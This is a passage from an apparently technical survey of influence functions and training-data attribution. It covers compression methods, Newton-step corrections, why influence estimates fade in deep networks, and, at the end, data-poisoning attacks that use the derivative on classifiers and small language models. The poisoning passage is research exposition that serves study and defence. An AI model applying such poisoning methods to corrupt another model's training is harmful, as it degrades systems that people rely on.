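LoRIF approximates each reduced matrix by a product of thin matrices. At rank one, the file stores the 384 × 96 matrix as a column of 384 numbers and a row of 96, or 480 numbers instead of 36,864. For D numbers per layer and rank c, storage falls from O(D) to O(c√D). LoRIF also keeps only the r strongest directions of the curvature matrix. For a layer with 147,456 reduced coordinates, the full curvature matrix takes 87 GB in single precision, while 4,096 directions take 2.4 GB.

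Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small:

| Method | Storage | Time for 487 queries | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | 0.394 |
| LoGRA, large | 574.9 GiB | 211 s | 0.312 |
| LoRIF, large | 511.0 GiB | 287 s | 0.343 |
| LoGRA, medium | 143.7 GiB | 56 s | 0.214 |
| LoRIF, medium | 16.6 GiB | 26 s | 0.207 |
| LoRIF, small | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s | 0.139 |

At medium size, LoRIF uses almost nine-tenths less storage than LoGRA, with little loss of accuracy. The fastest setting answers the queries in three seconds, but its LDS is only about a third of EK-FAC's. At its slowest setting, LoRIF is more accurate than LoGRA but takes longer.

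On a language model with 7 billion parameters, LoRIF reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB and the time for 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds. Retraining such a model many times takes too much compute, so Li and colleagues took one extra training step on the highest-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the query's text became. By this measure, LoRIF scored 0.50%, slightly below LoGRA's 0.55%. They also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, which contain much less text than was used to pretrain the model. Building the index still requires computing the gradient of every example once.

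Heo and colleagues compress the gradients further. They project each one onto the main directions found by EK-FAC, use principal component analysis to choose the best combinations of these directions, and store only the sign of each resulting coordinate. For each layer module, they also store the average absolute value of the coordinates as a scale, which replaces the individual sizes. For example, the coordinates (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) become (+, −, +) with a scale of 0.5. The query keeps its full coordinates, so only the training gradients lose precision. A sign takes one bit instead of sixteen, so the same space holds far more coordinates.

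For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces the gradient of one example from 62.4 GB to 115.6 KB, a factor of about 540,000. The compressed size excludes the matrices that all examples share. Heo and colleagues give about 1 GB for one module's principal-component matrix, and the size of the compressed gradient implies 448 modules, so these matrices take nearly 500 GB in total. The compressed gradients of about four million examples would take the same space. Computing and storing the gradients takes 0.247 seconds per example on one Nvidia B200 processor, or almost three days for a million examples.

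On GPT-2, the one-bit method had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than the other compression methods had with 1,536 KB. For models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues checked only how well the rankings agreed with those of EK-FAC, because retraining required too much compute. This test would not reveal errors in EK-FAC's own rankings.

### Unknowns for data points instead of parameters

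Sun and Valaee reduce the size of the linear system. They write the change in the parameters as a combination of the gradients of the model's outputs on the training data, much as w in a support vector machine is a combination of training inputs. The unknowns are the coefficients, one for each output on each training point. The coefficients for the removed points follow directly from the trained model, so only those for the retained points remain to be solved for, and the system gets smaller as more data is removed.

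One of their experiments uses a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and 2,000 training images in ten classes. The usual system has about 2.9 million unknowns, while the new one has 10,000 after half of the images are removed. Their method was generally faster than solving the usual system with conjugate gradients, and it produced models about as close to the retrained ones. It also works for infinitely wide networks, where the usual system would have infinitely many unknowns.

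The equations need a matrix with one row and one column for each output on each training point. In single precision, this matrix takes 1.6 GB for the 2,000 images and would take 1.2 TB for 55,000 MNIST images. To keep an ordinary network close to its linear approximation, as the method requires, Sun and Valaee strongly penalise moving the parameters away from a reference point. In their experiments, stronger penalties also made the network less accurate on test data.

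## How well does the derivative predict retraining on convex models?

The influence estimate for removing a training point is how much the parameters would change if they kept changing at their initial rate as the point's weight fell to zero. On a convex model with a positive definite Hessian, the implicit function theorem guarantees only that the initial rate is correct, so the extrapolation may still be inaccurate.

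In the three-point example, reducing the third point's weight by 1% and refitting raises θ̂ by 0.000770, close to the 0.000765 that the influence function predicts. Removing the point entirely raises θ̂ by 0.214, from 0.786 to 1, but the influence function predicts an increase of only 0.077.

### The removed point's share of the Hessian

The estimate is too small because it divides the third point's gradient, 1.071, by the full curvature of 14, which includes 9 from that point. Dividing by the remaining 5 gives 0.214, the same as refitting.

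A Newton step uses only the curvature that remains. For a set T of removed points, it predicts

change in θ̂ ≈ (Σ_{i∉T} ∇²θL(z_i, θ̂))⁻¹ Σ_{i∈T} ∇θL(z_i, θ̂).

The Newton step would be the influence estimate if its sum of Hessians included all the training points. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the Newton step is exact for a quadratic loss, because the Hessian does not depend on θ.

For least squares and two-class logistic regression, the correction for a single point is just a factor. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, obtain the Newton step by dividing the influence estimate by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage. In logistic regression, with H as the average Hessian and ŷ as the predicted probability of one of the classes,

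h = (1/n) ŷ(1 − ŷ) xᵀH⁻¹x.

The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) does not appear in least squares. A point's leverage is its share of the total curvature in the direction where that share is largest.

| Removed point | Leverage | Influence estimate | Newton step and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.071 | −0.015 | −0.016 |
| (2, 2) | 0.286 | −0.061 | −0.086 |
| (3, 2) | 0.643 | +0.077 | +0.214 |

The third point's estimated influence is only slightly larger than the second's, but its actual effect is two and a half times as large.

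Without regularisation, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by n. If we repeat each of the three points 100 times, one copy of the third point has a leverage of 0.0064, and the influence estimate for removing it is off by less than 1%. Strong regularisation also lowers leverage. A fixed penalty that adds 86 to the original curvature of 14 would reduce the third point's leverage to 0.09.

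An example can have high leverage even in a large data set. If a spam filter has a parameter for each word and some word occurs in only one email, that email provides all the curvature the data give for the word's parameter. With a weak penalty, the email's leverage is close to 1.

*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) also uses the Hessian of the remaining points to approximate the effect of removing one point in high dimensions, with an error that shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

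Outside least squares, the Newton step is usually only approximate. For example, a logistic regression with only an intercept, fitted to six positive and four negative labels, gives each label a 0.6 probability of being positive, so θ̂ = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Removing one positive label lowers θ̂ by 0.182. The influence function predicts a fall of 0.167, and the Newton step predicts a fall of 0.185. The Newton step accounts for the missing label but not for the change in the other labels' curvature as θ̂ moves.

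### Removing single images from MNIST

Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on the ten-digit MNIST model from the previous section, which they trained with an L₂ penalty of 0.01. This test met the assumptions behind the formula, unlike their tests on a support vector machine and a neural network.

Koh and Liang took a test image that the model misclassified and selected the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its test loss, helpful or harmful. They retrained the model without each of these training images in turn and compared the change in the test loss with the prediction. The predictions closely matched the actual changes, both when they solved the linear system exactly with conjugate gradients and when they used the sampling method. They plot the comparison but give no correlation coefficient, and they report that the trend held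 more broadly.

The test conditions favoured the influence function. There were seven times as many images as parameters, so even without the penalty, the average image could supply at most about 14% of the curvature in any direction. Koh and Liang also chose the images by their estimated influence, so they could not have found an image whose estimated influence was small but whose actual effect was large.

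### Removing groups

Measuring how much a model depends on data from one hospital or one group of annotators requires removing many training points at once. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its points, at least for a test prediction or a test loss. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested these sums on logistic regression with five data sets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. For each data set they formed 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training points. Some groups were random, but most consisted of points that were similar or had a large influence in the same direction, so that removing them would change the model substantially.

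The estimates ranked the groups well. Across the data sets and the three quantities Koh and colleagues measured, their rank correlation with the effects found by retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99. For naturally occurring groups in a language task, each made up of one crowdworker's examples, it was 0.77 to 0.86. But the estimates were often much too small, which a rank correlation does not show. The Newton step came much closer to the actual effects on the four data sets where it was computed, though less so on the hospital records.

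In the example with ten labels, removing three of the six positive ones lowers θ̂ by 0.693. The influence estimate of this decrease is 0.5, and the Newton step estimate is 0.714. The influence estimate again includes the curvature of the removed points, which now make up 30% of the data.

The exception was groups whose removal was predicted to lower the loss on a test point, for which the influence function did not consistently underestimate the effect. The logistic loss flattens as the prediction improves, so a straight-line estimate exaggerates the fall in the loss. This counteracts the underestimate of the change in the parameters.

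The influence function is not guaranteed to rank removals well either. Suppose it predicts that removing point A from a least-squares model will raise a test prediction by 1.0 and removing point B will lower it by 1.2, so that removing both will lower it by 0.2. If the points affect separate parameters, and A supplies 80% of the curvature for one parameter while B supplies 20% for the other, the actual changes are +5 and −1.5, so removing both raises the prediction by 3.5. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs in this way. They also showed that when the removed points are copies of a single point, the Newton step has the same sign as the influence estimate and is always at least as large. But their bound on the ratio between the two was too loose to explain the strong correlations on real data, which they left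 as an open question.

### Corrections that cost less than a Newton step

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add the next term of the expansion in the group's weight. Let f be the fraction of the data removed, H_T the average Hessian of the removed points and A the influence estimate divided by 1 − f. Their estimate of the parameter change after removal is then

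A + (f/(1 − f)) (H⁻¹H_T − I) A.

The division by 1 − f accounts for the smaller number of points. The second term accounts for the difference between the group's curvature and the average. Their theorem gives the terms for adding weight, and for removal only the first changes sign. For the third point in the least-squares example, the two terms are 0.115 and 0.053. Their sum, 0.168, is closer to the true value of 0.214 than the influence estimate of 0.077 is. In the example with ten labels, every label has the same curvature, so the second term is zero and the estimate equals the Newton step.

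The correction needs only one more Hessian-vector product than the influence estimate. It assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small, so the Hessian changes little as the parameters move.

Basu and colleagues tested their second-order estimate on logistic regression with artificial data and MNIST, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the training set. On MNIST, it improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55% when they removed half the data. That gain must come from the second term, because dividing every estimate by the same 1 − f, where f is the fraction removed, cannot change the correlation among groups of equal size. The improvement was slight for small random groups, but it was at least 15% at every size for groups of images from the same class.

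Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) instead divide each point's influence by 1 − h, where h is the point's leverage, and add up the results. They call this method rescaled influence functions. They tested it on five data sets of images, audio and email by removing 0.1% to 5% of the training points. The rescaled estimates agreed well with both retraining and the Newton step, whereas the ordinary ones were usually too small. The difference between the two estimates depended on leverage as expected. On film reviews, it was small when there were many more reviews than parameters and grew as they reduced the number of reviews. On pictures of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images, the ordinary estimate was accurate only under strong regularisation.

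Adding up the rescaled influences still leaves out curvature that the removed points share. For the three positive labels, which all act on the same parameter, the sum is 0.556, only a little better than the ordinary estimate of 0.5. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem therefore assumes that the gradients and Hessians of different points overlap little, which Rubinstein and Hopkins expect to be true in high dimensions.

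### Error bounds that do not require curvature everywhere

These experiments suggest that the Newton step is accurate, but earlier theory could not explain why. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins's 2026 paper, the existing bounds required that no single gradient be too large, that the Hessian change at a limited rate, and that the loss on the remaining data have curvature above a fixed positive level at every θ. Logistic regression does not meet the last condition, because its curvature falls toward zero as the parameters grow and its predictions approach 0 or 1.

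A penalty of strength λ restores a minimum curvature, but the bounds then grow like 1/λ³. The penalty that gives the best test loss shrinks roughly like d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the size of the data set. With this penalty, the earlier bounds for removing k points are about k²n/d², which increases with n even though the actual error decreases.

Rubinstein and Hopkins require curvature only near the point where the Newton step ends. Suppose the loss on the remaining data has curvature at least c in every direction within a distance r of this point. Suppose also that the change in the Hessian along the step, multiplied by the step, always has length at most g. The gradient at the end of the step then has length at most g. Within the distance r, moving away from the endpoint in any direction raises the slope in that direction by at least c per unit of distance, so the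 loss must be rising beyond a distance of g/c. If g/c is less than r, there is a minimum within g/c of the endpoint, and for a convex loss this is the retrained model.

We can check this for the removal of one positive label from the ten. The Newton step ends at θ = 0.2203. Within 0.1 of this value, the curvature of the remaining loss is at least 2.19, and g is 0.0117, so the retrained parameter must lie within 0.0053 of the endpoint. The actual distance is 0.0029. An argument that requires a minimum curvature over all θ would give no bound here, since there is no penalty.

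To find out how the errors grow, Rubinstein and Hopkins applied the theorem to logistic regression with independent Gaussian features, assuming that k and d are both much smaller than √n. They proved matching upper and lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, on the length of the error in the parameters:

| Removed points | Error of the Newton step | Gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step |
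|---|---|---|
| k chosen at random | kd/n² | (k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n² |
| the worst k | (k² + kd)/n² | (k² + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n² |

For random removals, the Newton step has a length of about √(kd)/n. Dividing by this length gives a relative error of about √(kd)/n for the Newton step and a relative gap of about (k + d)/n for the influence estimate, where d/n is the average leverage and k/n is the share of the data removed. With a million training points and 100 parameters, removing one point gives a relative error of roughly 0.001% for the Newton step and 0.01% for the influence estimate, ignoring constants and logarithms. Removing 100 points gives 0.01% and 0.02%, a difference that the unknown constants could cancel.

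The Newton step is therefore clearly better when the number of removed points is much smaller than the number of parameters. Judging by the rates, it is also better when the number of points removed at random is much larger than the number of parameters. If the two numbers are similar, or if an adversary picks more points than there are parameters, both methods' errors grow at the same rate.

For random removals, the theorem requires k and d to be far below √n, so both relative errors are small wherever it applies. The serious underestimates in the experiments occurred with up to a quarter of the data removed, or with about as many parameters as training points. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random removals hold until k and d reach some fixed fraction of n. The Newton step was also substantially more accurate in their simulation with 65,536 points and 512 parameters,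 which is twice √n.

Both parts of the gap can also be reduced with little extra computation. Rescaling by leverage corrects for d/n, and multiplying the additive estimate by n/(n − k) corrects for k/n. Rubinstein and Hopkins call the estimate with both corrections doubly rescaled influence functions. It came close to the accuracy of the Newton step in the simulation and on film reviews.

### What a Newton step costs

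Influence estimates for any number of groups use the same inverse Hessian, but a Newton step needs a new one for each group. The MNIST model has 7,840 parameters, so inverting the Hessians for 1,700 groups would take over 800 trillion multiplications. Koh and colleagues left MNIST out of their Newton comparison because of the computation involved.

For a small convex model, retraining may be better. Starting from θ̂, a few more Newton steps usually reach the new minimum, and each takes about as long as the first, so using a single step is faster only by a small factor.

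The leverage correction avoids computing new inverses, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found that it added negligible running time in their experiments. But they could compute the inverse Hessian explicitly. When a model is too large for that, computing every leverage exactly requires solving a linear system for each training point, whereas the influence estimate requires solving only one per query.

The Newton step also makes it harder to search for influential groups. A group's influence estimate is the sum of its points' estimates, so the k points with the largest individual scores form the group of size k with the largest estimated effect. With a Newton step or the second-order correction, a point's contribution depends on which other points are removed with it, so Basu and colleagues had to replace ranking by individual score with an approximate optimisation over possible groups.

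## What does the formula measure in a deep neural network?

The influence formula for convex models assumes that training reaches a minimum, that the curvature there is positive in every direction, and that no other minimum exists. Deep networks usually meet none of these conditions. We can still compute the formula at whatever parameters training produces if we first make H invertible, but we can't assume that the result estimates the effect of retraining.

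### When training stops early

Developers often stop training before the training loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of the loss is then not zero, so further training would change the parameters even if the data stayed the same.

Suppose we fit the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2) but stop training at θ = 0.5 instead of at the minimum, 0.786. The line then passes below the third point, so fitting that point better would raise θ. At θ = 0.5, the influence formula predicts that removing this point lowers θ by 0.107. Retraining on the other two points until convergence instead raises θ by 0.5, to 1. More than half of that rise, 0.286, would have happened if training had continued on all three points.

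In an appendix, Koh and Liang consider parameters that are near a minimum but not at it. They reweight one training point slightly and take a single Newton step. Part of the step comes from the existing gradient and is the same whichever point is reweighted. The rest depends on the reweighted point, and the influence function estimates this part. The estimates may therefore rank the training points correctly even when they get the total change wrong.

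### What damping changes

The loss can have directions of negative curvature if the network has not reached a minimum, and it usually has many flat directions if the network has more parameters than training data. Koh and Liang add a damping term, λI, to the Hessian to make it positive definite.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show that damping changes the retraining problem itself. The damped formula is the derivative, at ε = 0, of the parameters that minimise

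R(θ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖².

The damped formula estimates the result of retraining with a penalty that pulls the parameters toward their current values, θ̂, rather than toward zero as ordinary regularisation does.

The damping penalty λ may have to be large. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa and colleagues (2023) report that the Hessian of their ResNet, an image classifier, had an eigenvalue of about −5, while the network's regularisation was only about 0.0001. To make such a Hessian positive definite, λ must exceed about 5. With λ = 6, directions with curvature 1, 0.1 and 0 have inverse damped curvatures of 0.143, 0.164 and 0.167. The Hessian then makes little difference in these directions, and the influence estimate is close to a scaled inner product of the two gradients.

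Using the Gauss-Newton matrix avoids negative curvature. To deal with nearly flat directions, Schioppa and colleagues suggest letting the parameters change only in the directions where the curvature is largest in absolute value, but this also keeps directions with strongly negative curvature. They found no predictive power when their solver was conjugate gradients, which assumes a positive definite matrix. They recommend the conjugate residual method, which doesn't require this, so that a failure of the solver is not mistaken for a failure of the formula.

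### Many minima

Suppose a model with parameters a and b fits one training point exactly if a + b = 1 and another if a = 1. With squared losses, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 0). If we delete the second point, every pair with a + b = 1 is a minimum. Retraining from (1, 0), called a warm start, leaves the parameters unchanged, while retraining from (0, 0), a cold start, ends at (½, ½). The influence formula predicts no change because the deleted point's gradient is zero at (1, 0), so it agrees with the warm start.

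A cold start usually also uses new random initial parameters and a new random order of the training data. Either change can lead to a different model even if the data stay the same.

### The test on a small network

Koh and Liang's evidence for the formula in a neural network comes from one small experiment. They trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of the MNIST digits for 500,000 iterations. The network had not converged, as another 500,000 iterations lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. They then took the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image, removed them one at a time, and retrained for 30,000 steps from the trained parameters after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86.

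This result shows that the formula can be informative even when its assumptions fail, but the test conditions were favourable. The network had fewer parameters than training images, which is unusual for deep networks. The warm start also kept the retrained network close to the original solution, and the test covered only images with large estimated effects.

### The fragility results

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) extended this test to larger networks. They started with a network trained on measurements of iris flowers, small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with warm-start retraining. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with damping. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered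 the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and greater depth also made the estimates worse. Estimates from the sampling method for solving the linear system were only slightly less accurate than those from the exact Hessian, so the solver was not the main problem.

Basu, Pope and Feizi then compared image classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they used the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained from the trained parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss were:

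| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small network's results confirm Koh and Liang's, and the deeper networks do worse on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the pattern is less clear, and three of the networks do better without weight decay. Each number comes from a single test image. With 40 training images, a true correlation of zero can easily produce values between -0.3 and 0.3, so many of the differences may be due to chance.

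The correlation also depended on the choice of images. For LeNet on MNIST, it was 0.29 instead of 0.51 when the test image had median loss. For the small network with weight decay, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and they were considerably lower for training images with low estimated influence.

Basu, Pope and Feizi also tested a ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For two random test images, all correlations were below 0.15. They then trained for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images. This lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Changes of this size could easily hide the effect of removing one image, so the low correlations may reflect the retraining as much as the estimates.

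Bae, Ng and colleagues proposed an explanation for the fragility in 2022. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues still considered the cause unclear, and re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the estimates.

### From retraining to the influence estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues start with cold-start retraining and change one thing at a time until they arrive at the influence estimate. They measure each change by how far it moves the network's outputs on the training data. For a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, with the full Hessian in the influence formula, the average distances were:

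| Name | What changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters | 0.079 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty discourages moving away from them | 0.002 |
| Non-convergence gap | The network's current predictions replace the training labels | 0.082 |
| Linearisation error | A linear approximation replaces the retraining | 0.000 |
| Solver error | An approximate solver replaces the exact solution | 0.017 |

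Across experiments that included image classifiers and a small language model, Bae, Ng and colleagues found that the three gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy. They call these "gaps" because they come from estimating a different quantity, whereas linearisation and solver errors are errors in estimating that quantity. On the Concrete dataset, the proximity gap was smaller than the solver error, so damping contributed little to the discrepancy there.

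Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and wider networks had a smaller linearisation error. More damping made the linear system easier to solve but widened the proximity gap. These experiments showed no strong relationship with depth, unlike those of Basu, Pope and Feizi.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The question that remains after these changes has an exact form. Let θ_s be the parameters at which training stopped, f(θ, x_i) the network's output on training input x_i, and ℓ_i the loss on that point as a function of the output. The Bregman divergence between a new output y and the current output y_s is

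D_i(y, y_s) = ℓ_i(y) − ℓ_i(y_s) − ∇ℓ_i(y_s)ᵀ(y − y_s).

The divergence is the height of the loss above its tangent at the current output y_s. It is zero at y_s, and it is never negative if the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For the squared error ½(y − label)², the divergence is ½(y − y_s)², which does not depend on the label.

With ε as the extra weight on point z, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is the θ that minimises

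(1/n) Σ D_i(f(θ, x_i), f(θ_s, x_i)) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖².

The minimiser at ε = 0 is θ_s, even if training stopped early. Setting ε = −1/n gives the response to removing z. The model then fits z less well, while the other two terms keep its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values.

In the three-point example with θ_s = 0.5 and no damping, the current predictions 0.5, 1 and 1.5 replace the labels in the sum. Removing the third point then lowers θ to 0.2. The influence estimate, 0.393, is also below 0.5 but much closer to it, because it still includes the removed point's curvature. Ordinary retraining without the third point instead raises θ to 1.

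At θ_s the slope of each divergence with respect to the output is zero, so the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters does not contribute to the Hessian. What remains is the Gauss-Newton matrix G plus the damping, and the derivative of the PBRF at ε = 0 is exactly

−(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇θL(z, θ_s).

For this reason, *Steering by Influence* describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for a different object rather than an approximate influence for the original one. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also uses the PBRF as the quantity that influence functions approximate when a network has not converged.

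Bae, Ng and colleagues compared the estimated changes in test loss with the results of retraining and of minimising the PBRF objective. On a tenth of MNIST, with randomly chosen training images removed one at a time, they found the following linear and rank correlations:

| Compared with | Fully connected | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
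| Warm start | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

The estimates predict the results of either kind of retraining poorly but agree well with the PBRF. A high correlation with the PBRF is expected, since the formula is its derivative. This correlation shows that the linear approximation and the solver are accurate for single removals, but not that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, which do not depend on the exact result of retraining.

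### Why predictions fade

Schioppa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by following the parameters through further training. They first extend the formula to models that have not converged. If the Hessian is invertible at the trained parameters, then after a small change in the data weights, there is exactly one nearby point where the gradient is the same as before the change. The influence formula gives the rate at which this point moves. For the line stopped at 0.5, removing the third training point moves the parameter value with the same gradient to 0.2, which matches the PBRF. But training on the changed data is not guaranteed to reach that value.

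Two training runs that differ only in the weight of one example start to separate as soon as that example affects an update. In a direction with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the existing separation by 1 − ηh. With h = −5 and η = 0.1, the factor is 1.5, and ten such steps would multiply the separation by about 58 if the curvature stayed the same.

Schioppa and colleagues bound the distance between the two runs by

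CεS(1 + exp(2AS)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates so far, C limits how strongly the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient change with the parameters. For a fixed length of training, the bound is still proportional to ε, so a derivative can exist. But as S grows, the derivative can become so large that it describes only tiny changes in weight. Experiments with ResNet and BERT, a language model, showed that the distance does grow exponentially.

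To measure the effect on predictions, Schioppa and colleagues slightly reduced the weight of one training example at a time and continued training from a saved model. They used 32 training examples and 16 test examples, and kept the data order and all other random choices fixed. For BERT, the correlation between the influence scores and the actual changes in test loss was high after a few steps, but soon fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, it was never high and declined more slowly. The correlation also faded for a T5 language model and a vision transformer.

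Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps, but not of retraining in general. They tested a use that needs only this short-term prediction, which was correcting misclassified test examples. For each one, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, relabeled them with the test example's correct class, and trained the model on them for up to 50 steps. On BERT, this corrected far more errors than the same procedure with random examples that had the wrongly predicted label. On ResNet, the success rate was only 2% higher on average than with random examples.

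The PBRF also describes a change close to the trained model, but it limits the distance with a penalty instead of a number of steps. Damping acts much like a short training run in directions of positive curvature, where Koh and Liang's damping of 0.01 would correspond to about 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

### Random training runs

The comparisons above treat the result of retraining as a single model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the retrained model as a draw from a distribution, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. It defines the influence of an example as the difference between the distributions of a query's value when the model is trained with and without that example.

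The difference can be in the mean, the variance or the whole distribution. In one artificial regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A method that measures only the mean would miss the second example's importance.

This view also suggests another explanation for the poor results in leave-one-out tests, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues summarise as "not broken, just noisy". Suppose the effects of removing different examples typically differ by 0.01 in test loss, while the loss varies by 0.1 between random runs. If we retrain once per removal, even perfect predictions of the average effects have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the results. To measure an effect of 0.01 with a standard error of half its size, we need 800 runs with the example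 and 800 without it. If we remove ten examples whose effects are each this size and add up, eight runs with the group and eight without it give the same relative precision. Tests that remove groups and average over runs are therefore much more informative than a single leave-one-out run.

Random seeds cannot explain all the failures, because Schioppa and colleagues found that predictive power faded even when every random choice was fixed. However, if small differences grow exponentially, removing an example may change a single run almost as unpredictably as changing the seed would. The average over many runs could still change in a regular way.

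Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues estimate the new distribution by training several models and differentiating each training run with respect to the example's weight. On the concrete data, the distributions they predicted for removing a subset were closer to those from retraining without it than the original distributions were. They also prove, without assuming a convex loss, that under certain conditions the derivative of a training run approaches the influence function as training gets longer.

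Two of these conditions limit how far the proof applies to ordinary networks. The learning rates must shrink in a particular way over an unlimited run, and both the parameters and their derivatives must stay bounded. The exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured raises doubts about whether the derivatives stay bounded, at least over the finite runs used in practice.

### Does the formula still answer the original question?

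*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice, and presents the PBRF as a response to its unrealistic assumptions. The PBRF explains what the damped formula computes, but using it means no longer asking what the model would have been without an example. The same is true of Schioppa and colleagues' limit on the number of training steps. Either may be enough for someone who wants to correct a model with a little more training. But an attacker can't use either to predict what poisoned data will do to a network trained from scratch, and an investigator can't use either to determine whether a model would have made the same error without a particular document.

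The distributional approach stays closer to the original question of what retraining would produce, but its answer is a range of models. For a single run with fixed random choices, that question does seem to have an answer in deep networks. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC differentiates through the training steps, and its predictions closely matched the results of retraining. A linear prediction can therefore work even where the influence formula fails, provided that training is smooth enough.

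## What have attacks built on the derivative achieved?

Researchers have used the derivative to poison models ranging from linear classifiers to small language models. The attacks did the most damage to linear classifiers with little training data. They did less damage to neural networks, especially those trained for a long time on the poisoned data. The studies differ widely in how much the attacker knows and what share of the data the attacker controls.

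### One point among a hundred

Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on three pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. For each pair, they trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images and gave the attacker another 500 as a validation set. In the runs they show, adding one mislabelled digit and moving it along the gradient raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The digit caused some errors even before they moved it, but significantly fewer.

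Biggio and colleagues also added more attack points, one after another, and averaged the results over random choices of data. The error grew steadily with the share of poisoned points but varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small data sets. The figures for a single point come from example runs, so they do not measure the average effect of one point.

The attacker in these experiments knows the learning algorithm and the training data. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data a generally unrealistic assumption and present their results as a worst case, though a real attacker could use a substitute training set from the same source. The attacker also chooses the label of the added point, which they consider an important practical limitation. For example, a spam filter learns from the labels its users assign, so a spammer who writes a message can't choose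 its label.

As the point moved, it also came to look more like the class on its label. The bottom of the 7 straightened to resemble a 1, and noise around the outside of the 4 made it look rounder, like a 0.

A training set of 100 images may be unusually easy to poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, ran the attack on 1s and 7s with training sets of different sizes, always adding 3% poisoned points, and found that it was less effective on larger sets. A likely reason is that a model with one weight per pixel has 784 weights, but 100 images span at most 100 directions. In every other direction, only the regularisation penalty limits changes to the weights.

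### Edits too small to see

Koh and Liang edited existing training images instead of adding new ones, and didn't change the labels. Their model, trained on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of these 591 images separately, they looked for edits to the training images that would make the model misclassify it. Each edited image had to keep the original's 8-bit pixel values, so the two looked identical.

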